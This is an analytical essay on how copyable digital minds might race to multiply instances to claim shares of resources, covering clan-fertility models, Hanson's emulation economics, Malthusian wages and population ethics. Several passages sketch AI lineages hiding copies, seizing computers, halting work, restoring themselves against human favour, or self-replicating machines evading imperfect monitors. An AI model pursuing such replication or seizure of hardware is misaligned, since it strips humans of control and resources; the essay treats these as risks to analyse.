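De la Croix and Dottori wanted to explain why two Pacific islands had such different histories. According to the sources they used, the population of Easter Island (Rapa Nui) passed 10,000 sometime between 1400 and 1600, then collapsed. Only about 3,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived in 1722. Tikopia, in the Solomon Islands, kept a population of around 1,200 for centuries. Its people deliberately limited their numbers through contraception, celibacy, abortion and infanticide, and its chiefs preached zero population growth at a yearly ritual.

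In the model, the difference could have two causes. The Tikopians would have lost more by fighting, because their fields needed constant weeding and they had to spend time storing food for the roughly twenty cyclones that struck every decade. That suggests a higher ω. Having more people may also have been less of an advantage in a fight there. Parts of Tikopia are covered in razor-sharp rock, which favours defenders, while attackers could walk almost anywhere on Easter Island's gentle slopes. The two economists also accept an older explanation, that trees grew back more slowly on Easter Island because it was colder and drier.

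These readings of the landscape are plausible, but nobody measured ω or μ on either island. A more serious problem is that the collapse probably never happened.

In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021) fitted models of population change to radiocarbon dates from the island. According to Binghamton University's *Resilience, not collapse*, they found that the population grew steadily from the first settlement until 1722 and never exceeded a few thousand. Some of the models showed a possible decline, but only after European contact.

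The method assumes that more people leave more datable remains, and studies that use it disagree about whether there was a collapse. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020), which drew on 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 sites, still describes one. The genetic evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on that assumption. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) reports the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains date from 1670 to 1950. A severe crash in the 1600s would have left a mark in their DNA, and the paper's simulations ruled one out, though a milder fall remains possible.

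The large early population is doubtful too. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024) found that earlier researchers had overestimated the area of the island's rock gardens, and so the number of people the land could feed. The well-documented disaster came in the 19th century. The archaeologist Catrine Jarman writes in SAPIENS's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* that South American slave raids took as many as half of the islanders. Disease and forced migration removed many more, and by 1877 only 111 were left.

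Jarman also notes that only 2.5 per cent of the human remains show injuries, most of them healed. This counts against the old stories of civil war but not against the model, in which the clans never fight. The lack of a collapse is a bigger problem for the model, because the comparison with Tikopia was meant to explain why Easter Island collapsed and Tikopia didn't. The mathematics still shows how clans would behave if the assumptions held, but Easter Island isn't an example of clans behaving that way.

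### Births and censuses as political weapons

Better data come from Indonesia, where districts called regencies control jobs, contracts and public money, and local clans trade political support for a share of them. *Strategic Fertility, Education Choices, and Conflicts in Deeply Divided Societies* (Bezin, Chabé-Ferret and de la Croix, 2025) uses censuses from 1971 to 2010 to compare how many surviving children women had with the size of their religious group in their regency. The data cover more than three million women aged 45 to 59. Women in groups of median size had about 3.6 surviving children, while those in groups near the small end of the range had about 4. This fits the clan model, in which the smaller side has more children.

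The pattern held when the researchers allowed for the women's religion and education and left out migrants. It did not hold in the smallest groups, the bottom 5 per cent, where women had fewer children. Small groups also gave their children about half a year more schooling. Bezin and colleagues suggest this is because education brings power too, for instance through civil service posts.

They found similar patterns in Malaysia and China, but in only one of the four African countries they examined, and none in Thailand. These are correlations, and something else about small communities might explain them. Janus (2013), in *The political economy of fertility*, adds some support by comparing countries. Birth rates were higher where ethnic diversity coincided with weak institutions, as one would expect if groups were competing for resources that the law did not protect.

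A case closer to an experiment points the other way. Many Chinese families in Malaysia consider the Year of the Dragon a lucky time to have a child, while Malays don't share the belief. *Superstition, Fertility, and Interethnic Spillovers* (Beam and Shrestha, 2020) reports that the Chinese birth rate rose by 14.3 per cent in the dragon years of 1976 and 1988. Malay births fell by 1.9 per cent, and by more in places with a Chinese majority or poor public services, whereas they should have risen if the Malays had been racing. Malay parents seem to have been avoiding crowded hospitals and schools. A one-year spike is a weak test of racing, since nobody would expect it to shift the balance of power for long, but the case does show that crowding can discourage births among the other group.

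The theory in Bezin and colleagues' paper suggests why parents might behave this way. In it, the size of a group has no effect on how many children its households have if each household decides for itself, but it does when a shared norm, such as a religious teaching, coordinates them. A population race therefore requires groups that can coordinate their households' decisions.

In Nigeria, politicians competed over the census count itself. Quartz's *The story of how Nigeria's census figures became weaponized* explains that population figures determined seats in parliament, regional revenue and the distribution of civil service jobs. Before the 1962 census, southern politicians who wanted to end the north's dominance used pamphlets, radio, schools, churches and mosques to urge people to be counted. According to the National Population Commission's *Census Enumeration*, the preliminary total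 was 45.26 million, with slightly more people outside the north than in it. Northern politicians rejected the result, and the prime minister cancelled it.

The 1963 recount put Nigeria's population at 55.6 million, about 10 million more than the count a year earlier. Country Studies' *Census History* calculates that this implied growth of 5.8 per cent a year since the census of the early 1950s and calls that rate "virtually impossible". A sudden rise in births did not cause the increase. When a rule rewards numbers on paper, inventing people is easier than raising them. A lineage could similarly register instances that it never ran, though these would be of little help in a fight.

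### From clans to copies

Four differences between clans and lineages bear on how hard they would race.

**Speed.** A generation in the simulations lasts 20 years, but a lineage with spare computers might multiply a hundredfold during a break in the talks. The lineages' sizes would then no longer be fixed before bargaining began, and either side could respond to a poor offer by growing. This makes the race faster and gives outsiders less time to stop it. But it also makes the number of instances already running less important. If Ada can start 300 instances within an hour, Ben must take them into account whether or not they are running. The two might then compete by stockpiling computers, which still uses up resources but creates fewer minds.

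Families in a clan are tempted to free-ride, because each bears the burden of raising its own children while the whole clan shares the added strength. Copies that share one set of goals don't have this problem, which intensifies the race between lineages. Under the head-count rule, by contrast, shared goals restrained copying. Bostrom and Shulman add that members of such a group may be willing to sacrifice themselves, so the threat of punishing individuals would not deter them.

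Being identical is also a weakness. An attacker with one copy of a mind could experiment on it until an attack worked, then use that attack on the whole lineage. A thousand identical instances might then be little harder to defeat than ten. In the formula, this means a low μ. If μ = 1/2 and nothing is lost in a fight, Ada and Ben would spend 300 on copying instead of 600.

**An attack on digital minds can destroy less than a war between humans**, which tends to ruin what the two sides are fighting over. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its output. Even if all the victims die, the attacker loses little, so ω in the model is close to zero, where the incentive to copy is greatest.

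**Dependence on hardware.** Unlike a grown child on Tikopia, who can pick up a weapon, an instance on a rented server stops when the server's owner shuts it off. As long as others own the computers and can shut them down, a lineage gains little power from its numbers, and the other three differences matter much less. This is probably the strongest restraint on the race, but it protects people only from the lineages. A company or state that owned the hardware could multiply instances to strengthen its own position, and other owners would then have reason to do the same. The restraint also disappears if a lineage buys enough hardware of its own or takes control of someone else's.

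### Can a rule hold against numbers?

Suppose the law gives Ada and Ben half of the 1,200 each, however many instances they run. If the law were certain to hold, neither would gain by copying. But if they can also fight, Ada will prefer fighting to her legal half once her chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the sum that would survive, exceeds one half. With μ = 1, this happens when she outnumbers Ben by more than

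1/(1 − 2ω) to 1.

If a fight would destroy a tenth of the sum, a lead of 1.25 to 1 is enough. She needs 2 to 1 if it would destroy a quarter, and 5 to 1 if it would destroy 40 per cent. When half or more would be lost, no lead is large enough. A human group might need generations to outnumber its neighbour five to one, so a rule that holds up to that lead could last a long time among humans, but a lineage of digital minds could reach it in an afternoon.

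Some rules that ignore population growth have lasted. As Patel (2026) explains in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*, India has for half a century divided the seats in its lower house by the states' 1971 populations. States that grew faster gained no seats. Parliament has approved a bill that would raise every state's seats by 50 per cent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *No Injustice to South India in Delimitation* (2026). The chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, quoted in Prokerala's *All parties must support Delimitation Bill, women's reservation* (2026), said that southern India would go from 129 seats to 195 and its share would stay at 23.76 per cent.

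The Indian rule limited the power that could have overturned it. Faster-growing states had more people but no additional votes in parliament with which to change the formula, and they had no armies of their own. A rule for digital minds might lack this advantage, because a lineage that could seize computers, or bring the economy to a halt by stopping work, would hold power that no seat formula controls. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might receive less political power than similar minds with a different origin. That would reduce the reward for making voters, but it would not reduce any ability the copies had to seize computers or stop work.

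They also think that a race to grow until one side is overwhelmingly dominant may be more likely than an immediate attack, which would bring heavy losses. Once a party is dominant, it can coerce the others with few losses. So a rule might appear to work for years because everyone obeys it while building up strength.

### Making a fight costly

One response is to raise ω deliberately, for example by setting disputed computers to wipe themselves if anyone seizes them. If half of the 1,200 would be lost in a fight, Ada and Ben cut their spending on copies from 600 to 300, and an equal split becomes safe no matter how far one side outnumbers the other.

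The parties may still fight under this arrangement. De la Croix and Dottori assume that the clans always reach a deal, but real parties may misjudge each other's strength, especially if they can hide copies. Compared with a fight that destroys nothing, the arrangement saves 300 on copying but loses 600 whenever a fight breaks out, so it is financially worthwhile if the chance of a fight is below one half. The acceptable chance is lower if the minds have interests of their own, because wiping the computers would also kill the instances running on them.

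### Treaty bots

The parties could instead bind themselves not to fight or copy. Bostrom and Shulman imagine *treaty bots*, AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Exact copies of a bot would have the same commitment, and a bot could apply terms that require judgement, which work badly in ordinary contracts. For many purposes, a bot would need to be at least as capable as a human.

Each side would have to trust the bot. They could build it together so that both understood how it worked, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Or the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it. That removes most of the risk of a hidden trick, but the less capable side may not be able to build a good enough bot. The procedure is therefore least likely to work when the gap in ability is large, which is when the less capable side most needs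 protection.

The bot must also be able to act on what it finds. To enforce a limit on copying, it needs control over the computers or enough force to stop a lineage that ignores the limit. If the lineages could grow more powerful than the bot, it could not reliably enforce the limit. Bostrom and Shulman would put autonomous AI security forces under the joint control of several parties, with safeguards against their use in a coup.

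They are also more confident that AI could help enforce agreements than that it could help parties reach them. A party may refuse a reasonable deal in the hope of getting a better one, and reliable enforcement doesn't remove that temptation. Reliable enforcement may even intensify copying before the deal. Suppose Ada and Ben know that next year they will sign a treaty that divides 1,200 a year for ten years according to their strength on the day of signing. They would then be competing for all 12,000 at once. With ω = 0 and μ = 1, each would run 3,000 instances for that one year, and together they would spend 6,000, the same as they would have spent racing for ten years at 600 a year. To save anything, the treaty would have to base the shares on something that last-minute copying cannot change, as India did when it kept using the 1971 census.

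## What happens to each copy's standard of living?

When the race between Ada and Ben stops, 600 instances share 1,200 a year. Each receives 2 and pays 1 to keep running, whereas each original received 600 before the copying began. Thomas Malthus gave the best-known account of how population growth can lower incomes. He argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. People who have more than they need to live on raise more children, who must then share the same amount of land. Income per head falls until people can afford only enough children to replace themselves. A better plough makes everyone richer for a while, but the population grows until people are as poor as before, and there are more of them.

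Digital minds could become poor in this way while dividing a fixed surplus, to which extra copies add nothing. They could also become poor while working for wages, in which case the copies' work increases total output even as the wage falls.

### Dividing a fixed surplus

If m identical lineages run K = V × (m − 1)/(m × c) instances in all, each instance receives

V/K = c × m/(m − 1).

With V = 1,200 and c = 1, the results are:

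| Lineages (m) | Instances in all | Each instance receives | Left after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 900 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,080 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

A larger surplus increases the number of instances but doesn't change the income of each, just as larger harvests increase the population but not its standard of living in Malthus's theory. If the surplus V rises from 1,200 to 12,000, two lineages run 6,000 instances in total instead of 600, and each instance still receives 2.

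Instances live better when only one lineage copies itself. In the earlier case of three humans and one lineage, each of the 60 claimants, human or digital, receives 20. That may be plenty for a digital mind but far too little for a human.

Lineages may also differ in how well they want their copies to live. Suppose Ada won't make a copy unless she can spend 5 a year on it, while Ben will make one for 1. Ada then runs about 33 instances and Ben about 167, and each instance receives 6. Ada can keep to her standard against one frugal rival, but Ben's lineage gets five sixths of the surplus. If another lineage as frugal as Ben's joins, the two together set the income of everyone who depends on the surplus at about 2 each. Ada then makes no copies, and her original also receives only 2.

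### The contract lawyer

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion about wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). An upload is a brain emulation, and Hanson assumed that people would learn to copy brains before they could write equally capable software from scratch. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, but most of his argument applies to any workers that can be copied.

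Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. She might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. It might, if its wages and the interest on any money it was given covered some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so it doesn't need a gift.

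Hanson then allows that the lawyer may enjoy the company of her copies and dislike competing with them for work. These feelings change the lowest expected income at which she will agree to a copy, but she will still go on agreeing until wages have fallen to that level. Each copy is a trained lawyer from its first day, so the main delays are in arranging loans, building hardware and finding clients.

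Most uploads might refuse such offers. Hanson thinks this would make little difference, because a few willing uploads could supply the whole market. He explains in a footnote that "a few" means enough uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. If one lawyer will work for 10 and the others want 50, copies of the first can undercut the rest. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their work, even though there are now more lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one person. The wage has fallen to the lowest level that some existing mind will accept, before any evolution has happened.

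Selection then changes how little pay minds will accept. The minds that agree to low pay make the most copies, so capable minds that value life even when it is hard soon become typical. Copying passes on values more reliably than upbringing does. Lenders speed this up by seeking out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay.

Hanson argues that wages could stop falling when almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage, or when lower pay would reduce a worker's productivity so much that the worker couldn't afford even the lower standard of living. With the values people have now, few would work at subsistence level, so wages would stop falling early, but Hanson expects selection to change those values.

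But he doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Over many generations, evolution would favour the lineages that earned the best long-run return on everything they paid for, including copies, training and leisure. Lineages that were reluctant to copy would hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth, while those that copied for the sake of it would become numerous and then fall behind. Spending on "frills" that don't pay for themselves would disappear.

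### How poor is a poor emulation?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) considers an economy in which brain emulations, or *ems*, compete for jobs. He expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting, powering and cooling an em's hardware by the time people have made such ems from scans of 1,000 humans and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak them.

He told Gizmodo that an em's pay must cover its hardware, its share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Suppose hardware costs 1 a year and training an accountant, spread over a career, costs 1,000 a year. If 10,000 copies share the training cost, each must earn 1.1 plus the extra. Scarce talent no longer earns much of a premium, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as any other.

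The prediction still depends on the two conditions from 1994. In a passage that Econlib's review quotes, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

An em living on a subsistence income can have a pleasant life, though the income doesn't guarantee one. Ems at this income need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion, and they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings. They are poor mainly in that they have little to spare. They might work 12 hours a day, and they earn too little to stop.

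### When output rises and wages fall

Suppose the most valuable accounting job is worth 31 a year and each additional instance does work worth 0.1 less than the one before. Every instance earns the value of the last instance's work, and running an instance costs 1. Each lineage makes the number of copies that maximizes its total income.

| Who makes the copies | Instances | Wage | Total output | Output after running costs |
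|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lineage | 150 | 16 | 3,525 | 3,375 |
| Two lineages | 200 | 11 | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| Nine lineages | 270 | 4 | 4,725 | 4,455 |
| Anyone who wishes | 300 | 1 | 4,800 | 4,500 |

Going from one lineage to unrestricted copying cuts the wage from 16 to 1 but raises output after running costs by a third, because clients gain more than the instances lose. In the race for a fixed surplus, greater rivalry also makes each instance poorer, but no client gains and less is left over in total.

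Recent economic models of AI usually deal with human wages, but their logic applies to copied workers too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, assumes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing and that available computing keeps growing. In his model, computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and human labour is worth at most the computing needed to replace it.

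For example, suppose replacing a bookkeeper takes 10 units of computing and each unit produces output worth 3. A bookkeeper then earns 30. With 100 bookkeepers and 1,000 units of computing, output is 6,000, and half goes to the bookkeepers. If computing grows to 9,000 units, output rises to 30,000. The bookkeepers still earn 30 each, but their share of output falls to a tenth.

The human bookkeeper can keep the wage of 30, but a digital mind doing the same job would have to pay all of it to the owner of its hardware, because it needs 10 units of computing at 3 each. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of growth if automation is sufficiently advanced. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, but only because he counts ems (brain emulations) as workers. Ems would still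 spend much of their wages on renting hardware.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* gives a milder picture of the near future. In its extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, while pay for cognitive work is 11.5 per cent below what it would have been without AI. Pay in other occupations grows faster than it otherwise would. The pattern is the same as in the accounting example, except that it affects only some kinds of work.

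Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to move towards "machine subsistence levels" once natural resources become the limit on making more minds. That income might be too low to support humans, or older digital minds that use computing less efficiently. If the state then topped up every instance's income, it would set off the same race as a basic income would, so Shulman and Bostrom call the claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable".

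### Short lives

Yearly income is a poor measure of living standards for a copy that exists for only an afternoon. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a firm can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition, and that economic pressure could make this very frequent. The deleted minds would be psychologically mature but recently created, and could have lived much longer if someone had paid to keep them running.

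Even a mind that covers its original costs may not survive. Suppose an older digital accountant does work worth 1.2 a year on hardware that costs 1 a year to supply, and a new edition does work worth 1.5 on the same hardware. While hardware is scarce, the new edition can bid the rent above 1.2, which is more than the older one can pay. If manufacturers can build more hardware, the rent falls and both can pay it. If a shortage of energy or materials prevents this, the older mind remains priced out.

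In Hanson's blog post *Ems Like Alters?*, employers train one em at great expense, make millions of cheap copies and evict them when the training is out of date. Most of the ems in his book are temporary copies that end after a short task, often one that feels to them like an hour. He thinks they would see ending less as death than as a part of themselves they chose not to remember.

Some ems could retire instead by running more slowly. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an em at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much as one at human speed. A small sum could keep it running for a very long time by the calendar, though it would experience only a thousandth of that time.

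### Could lineages protect their incomes by copying less?

In the accounting example, a single lineage stops copying at 150 instances, when the wage is 16. For this reason, Hanson expects some families of copies to centralise decisions about copying, so that individual members are no longer free to make more. Even with two lineages the wage is 11, so a few lineages could stay comfortable without any agreement.

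But they need to keep out everyone else who could do the job. An upload with no legal training could borrow money, study, and copy itself once qualified, as long as the wage covered the cost of learning. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could limit copying, but it would require close surveillance, which is hard to manage. This answer to the objection doesn't depend on evolution, because one willing outsider with access to hardware can start undercutting the others immediately.

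Over a longer period, selection also works against restraint. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages that spread when people deploy them. Instances can use all their resources to multiply or use some to help humans. If every lineage benefits equally from the help, those that contribute nothing grow faster and displace the helpful ones. Helping survives if humans favour the helpful lineages, for instance by restoring them first after a failure that hits many instances at once.

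A lineage that holds back from copying faces the same problem, because its restraint keeps up wages for every lineage in the trade while it alone gives up growth. Such restraint might last if customers or hardware owners rewarded it. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, these rewards stop working if humans can't reliably tell which lineages deserve them or if the AI systems learn to restore themselves. A growing AI population can also spread limited human help too thinly to matter.

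### Could ownership keep copies out of poverty?

Landowners prospered in Malthus's world because land was scarce. A reader commenting on *Ems Like Alters?* suggests that the scarce resource in a world of emulations (ems) would be the blueprint of a good mind. If an em's descendants owned its blueprint, the rents would go to them, and they would not have to live at subsistence.

Hanson's wage formula shows how large those rents could be. Suppose an instance of Ada does work worth 3, an instance of her closest rival does work worth 2.5, each costs 1 to run, and competition has driven the rival's pay down to that cost. Ada can charge up to 1.5, because clients would do better with the rival at any higher price. That leaves a rent of 0.5, which equals her advantage over the rival. The rent would be much larger if she had no close rival, and if someone else owned her design, it would go to them.

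A lineage can also live on income from capital, but copying shrinks each instance's share. If Ada's lineage owns computers that bring in 1,000 a year, one instance could live on all of that, while a thousand instances would have 1 each. If the original instead kept the computers and let each copy start with nothing, as Hanson's lawyer does, there would be one rich Ada and many poor ones.

Selection slowly weakens this protection, but only in relative terms. An owner who spends her income instead of reinvesting it will hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth, but she need not become poorer. Hanson tells people who don't want to be copied to expect rich but marginalised descendants.

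*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on whether humans would lose influence to AI, uses the same reasoning in favour of humans. If copying drives AI wages down to the cost of computing, AI systems have little income to spend, and humans' income from capital exceeds it. This is less secure than it sounds, because two lineages dividing a fixed surplus still keep half of their gross income, which they could use to buy capital of their own.

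### Could growth outrun copying?

Econlib's review calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" as an account of biological people. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) found that even before the Industrial Revolution, population growth in England pushed wages down weakly enough for them to escape the "iron law of wages", the claim that wages always return to subsistence, for long periods. They estimate that productivity grew by only 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800. A population of digital minds could grow by that much in moments.

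Rapid growth alone would not solve the problem. The economy in *The Age of Em* might double every few weeks, yet wages stay low because factories can produce new workers as fast as they produce other equipment. The average standard of living rises only if output grows faster than the number of minds.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why investment in capital might keep wages up for a time but not forever. Output depends on labour, on capital such as machines and buildings, and on things like land that investment cannot increase. If labour and capital double while land stays fixed, output less than doubles. Suppose doubling land alone would raise output by about 7 per cent. Each doubling of labour and capital then lowers output per worker by nearly 7 per cent, and ten doublings cut it by about half.

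Better technology can make up for this, and a large population of AI researchers might improve it quickly. Epoch AI thinks wages could therefore keep rising for many years after AI can do every job. But improvement must eventually reach physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10 to the power 129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When improvement slows, wages fall, and their floor is the cost of running an AI instead of the price of a human's food.

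The essay gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will drop below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These are informed guesses, not results from a fitted model. Even if wages fell that low, people could still live on dividends or welfare. The long-run argument assumes only that copying continues and a resource runs short, so it doesn't depend on anyone's values changing.

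When lineages divide a surplus by head count, economic growth raises each copy's income only until the lineages make more copies. That may take no longer than finding the hardware to run them.

### What if minds don't want copies?

Here the Malthusian prediction relies most heavily on selection. Even if most minds refuse to make copies that would live in poverty, the few that are willing may copy themselves enough to fill the labour market. But if even the most willing minds insist on a comfortable income for their copies, wages stop falling at that level until minds that accept less appear and spread.

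Among humans, selection for higher fertility is slow. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a North American religious group that is still a small minority after averaging nine children per family for a century. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2019) forecasts world fertility if children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large families. According to the blog post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the forecast assumes a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years. It puts fertility in 2100 at 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 without inheritance, so selection would take most of a century to add less than half a child per woman.

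Copies would inherit far more of their original's traits than children inherit from their parents, and they could reproduce far sooner. Suppose one mind in a million accepts very low pay, and such minds double in number relative to the others with each round of copying. After about 20 rounds, they would make up half the population. That would take 600 years at one round every 30 years, roughly a human generation, but only about 20 days at one round a day.

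However, selection can only spread types that already exist. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adapt when its environment changes. Natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type is initially very rare. Adaptation is faster if individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. If learning works well enough, adaptation is fastest when individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

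Hanson's lenders would search in this way for minds that accept hard lives, and so would a company that trained many versions of an AI and deployed the most willing workers. The objection that minds may not want copies is therefore stronger for emulations, whose values come from the people scanned, than for AI systems whose developers can influence what they want. The objection is strongest where the law lets a mind refuse and forbids altering it to make it agree.

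### Machines that make too many machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a case in which over-copying spreads without anyone wanting it. Machines produce one kind of output, which can be used as goods for people or as new machines. Each machine uploads its own software onto the machines it makes, and that software determines how many machines each one makes before it switches to producing goods. The supply of electricity is fixed, and humans decide how much each machine gets.

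Suppose that H machines produce 20 × √H. With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of it replaces machines that wear out, and people consume the other 100, which is the most they can consume with any number of machines. With 400 machines, output doubles to 400, but replacing machines uses all of it, so people consume nothing.

An error in the software might create a few machines that make slightly more than one replacement each. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for such machines. Firms then have no reason to give them the electricity to multiply, and they die out. If buyers can't tell the faulty machines from the others at all, the faulty ones receive as much electricity as the others and gradually displace them.

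Ely and Szentes prove that monitoring that is very accurate but imperfect can't stop every fault from spreading. As a fault becomes smaller, the faulty machine's advantage in reproduction shrinks, but the market's ability to detect and penalise the fault shrinks much faster, so a small enough fault always spreads. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

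This seems to contradict Hanson, who expected lineages that copied too much to fall behind, but the two cases differ in who pays for the copies. Hanson's uploads pay out of their own wealth, so wasteful copying leaves them with less to invest. In Ely and Szentes' model, firms pay, and they can't reliably tell which machines are wasteful. Sharing by head count also protects wasteful copies, because every instance gets a share whether or not its work is worth anything.

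The theorem describes the market's final state but not how long it takes to get there. Only small faults go undetected in the market, and a machine with a small fault multiplies only slightly faster than other machines. People might therefore have a long time to notice that the number of machines was rising and their own consumption was falling, and in this model they can still turn off the electricity.

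## Is the surplus wasted if the copies are glad to exist?

When Ada and Ben race, they spend half of the 1,200 on running instances, and an economist would normally count that money as wasted. The 20 that the market trader spent on an empty stall was wasted, because it did nobody any good. But the money spent on Ada's copies keeps minds running, and those minds may enjoy their lives, so anyone who calls it waste has to explain why their enjoyment doesn't count.

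We need to know how much an instance benefits from a given income before we can compare two instances that each receive 600 a year with 600 instances that each receive 2.

### From income to welfare

Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. That gives

welfare = ln(y/s),

where ln is the natural logarithm, y is yearly income, and s is the *zero point*, the income at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. Suppose first that any instance that can pay its running cost has a life worth living, so s = 1. Then suppose that it needs more than three times its running cost, so s = 3.

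| Zero point (s) | Outcome | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 instances with 600 each | 6.40 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 600 instances with 2 each | 0.69 | 416 |
| 3 | 2 instances with 600 each | 5.30 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 600 instances with 2 each | −0.41 | −243 |

With the lower zero point, copying multiplies total welfare by more than 30. With the higher one, it creates 598 minds whose lives are bad for them. The ranking by total welfare switches when s is about 1.96. Average welfare falls in both cases.

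The logarithm matters as much as the zero point. If welfare simply equalled the income left after running costs, the two originals would have 599 each, or 1,198 together, and the 600 instances would have 600 together. Measuring the loss in money therefore assumes that an extra unit benefits someone with 600 as much as someone with 2. This is implausible for humans, and presumably for brain emulations, but it may be less implausible for an AI. According to *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Shulman and Bostrom think that developers could design digital minds that never get used to a pleasure, and such a mind might benefit from all 600 units.

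### Ranking populations of different sizes

Philosophers disagree about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main theories and finds serious objections to all of them.

On the total view, the outcome with more total welfare is better, so copying is an improvement if s is below 1.96. On the average view, copying makes things worse at either zero point. But the average view also implies that adding a miserable mind can be better than adding many minds with positive welfare, an odd result that philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose s = 1 and someone outside the race could pay for extra minds. Adding 598 minds with a welfare of 0.69 would lower the average from 6.40 to 0.71, while adding one miserable mind with a welfare of −1 would lower it only to 3.93.

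In some compromise theories, extra lives count for less as the population grows. With s = 1, each of the two originals is about nine times as well off before copying as each of the 600 instances is afterward. Copying is therefore an improvement only if 600 lives count for more than about nine times as much as two.

On a *critical-level* view, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level, α. Parfit (2016) describes people who take this view to avoid ranking huge populations with poor lives above small ones with excellent lives. The value of an outcome is found by subtracting α from average welfare and multiplying the result by the number of lives. With s = 1 and α = 1, the outcome with two originals has a value of 10.8, and the outcome with 600 instances has a value of −184. With s = 1, copying is better only if α is below about 0.67.

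In the logarithmic model, raising the critical level has the same effect on the ranking as raising the zero point, but it allows that an instance with an income of 2 may be rightly glad to exist even though its existence makes the world worse. Greaves points out that using a critical level also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If the critical level α is high, adding a few minds in misery can be better than adding many whose lives are fairly good.

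Other philosophers think that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Greaves quotes Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". Only the two originals exist in both outcomes, and each falls from 600 to 2. On this view, copying does harm, and the copies' happiness doesn't make up for it.

This neutrality is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Suppose that adding a copy with an income of 2 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and that adding the same copy with an income of 20 does too. The two additions would then be equally good, but the second is clearly better. Shulman and Bostrom object that strict views of this kind give us no reason to prevent climate change from harming people who don't exist yet. *Questions about and Objections* replies that one can accept this objection and still deny that creating happy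 people is good, because these are separate claims.

If a copy of Ada is still Ada, asking who is worse off doesn't settle the matter either. She goes from one life at 600 to 300 lives at 2. She gains if her welfare is the sum over her instances and loses if it is the average. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* is close to the average view. It expresses a wish for as many as possible of its writer's future selves to be happy, but not for there to be more of them.

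### The Repugnant Conclusion

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) compares a population with very good lives to one that is twice as large but in which everyone is worse off. On the total view, the larger population is better if its members are more than half as well off as those in the smaller one, just as two bottles that are more than half full hold more than one full bottle. Repeating this step leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Nothing bad happens to these people, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". The total view thus implies that some population like this would be better than ten billion people with an excellent quality of life, which Parfit calls the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

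The race between Ada and Ben moves in the same direction, from two very well-off minds to 600 much poorer ones, although neither lineage is trying to increase total welfare. Parfit compares his enormous population to Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, a being who gains more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. He thinks we can't really imagine one person with a life millions of times better than ours, but we can easily imagine a great many people with poor lives. Shulman and Bostrom discuss how mass-produced digital minds could come to have such a collective claim on resources.

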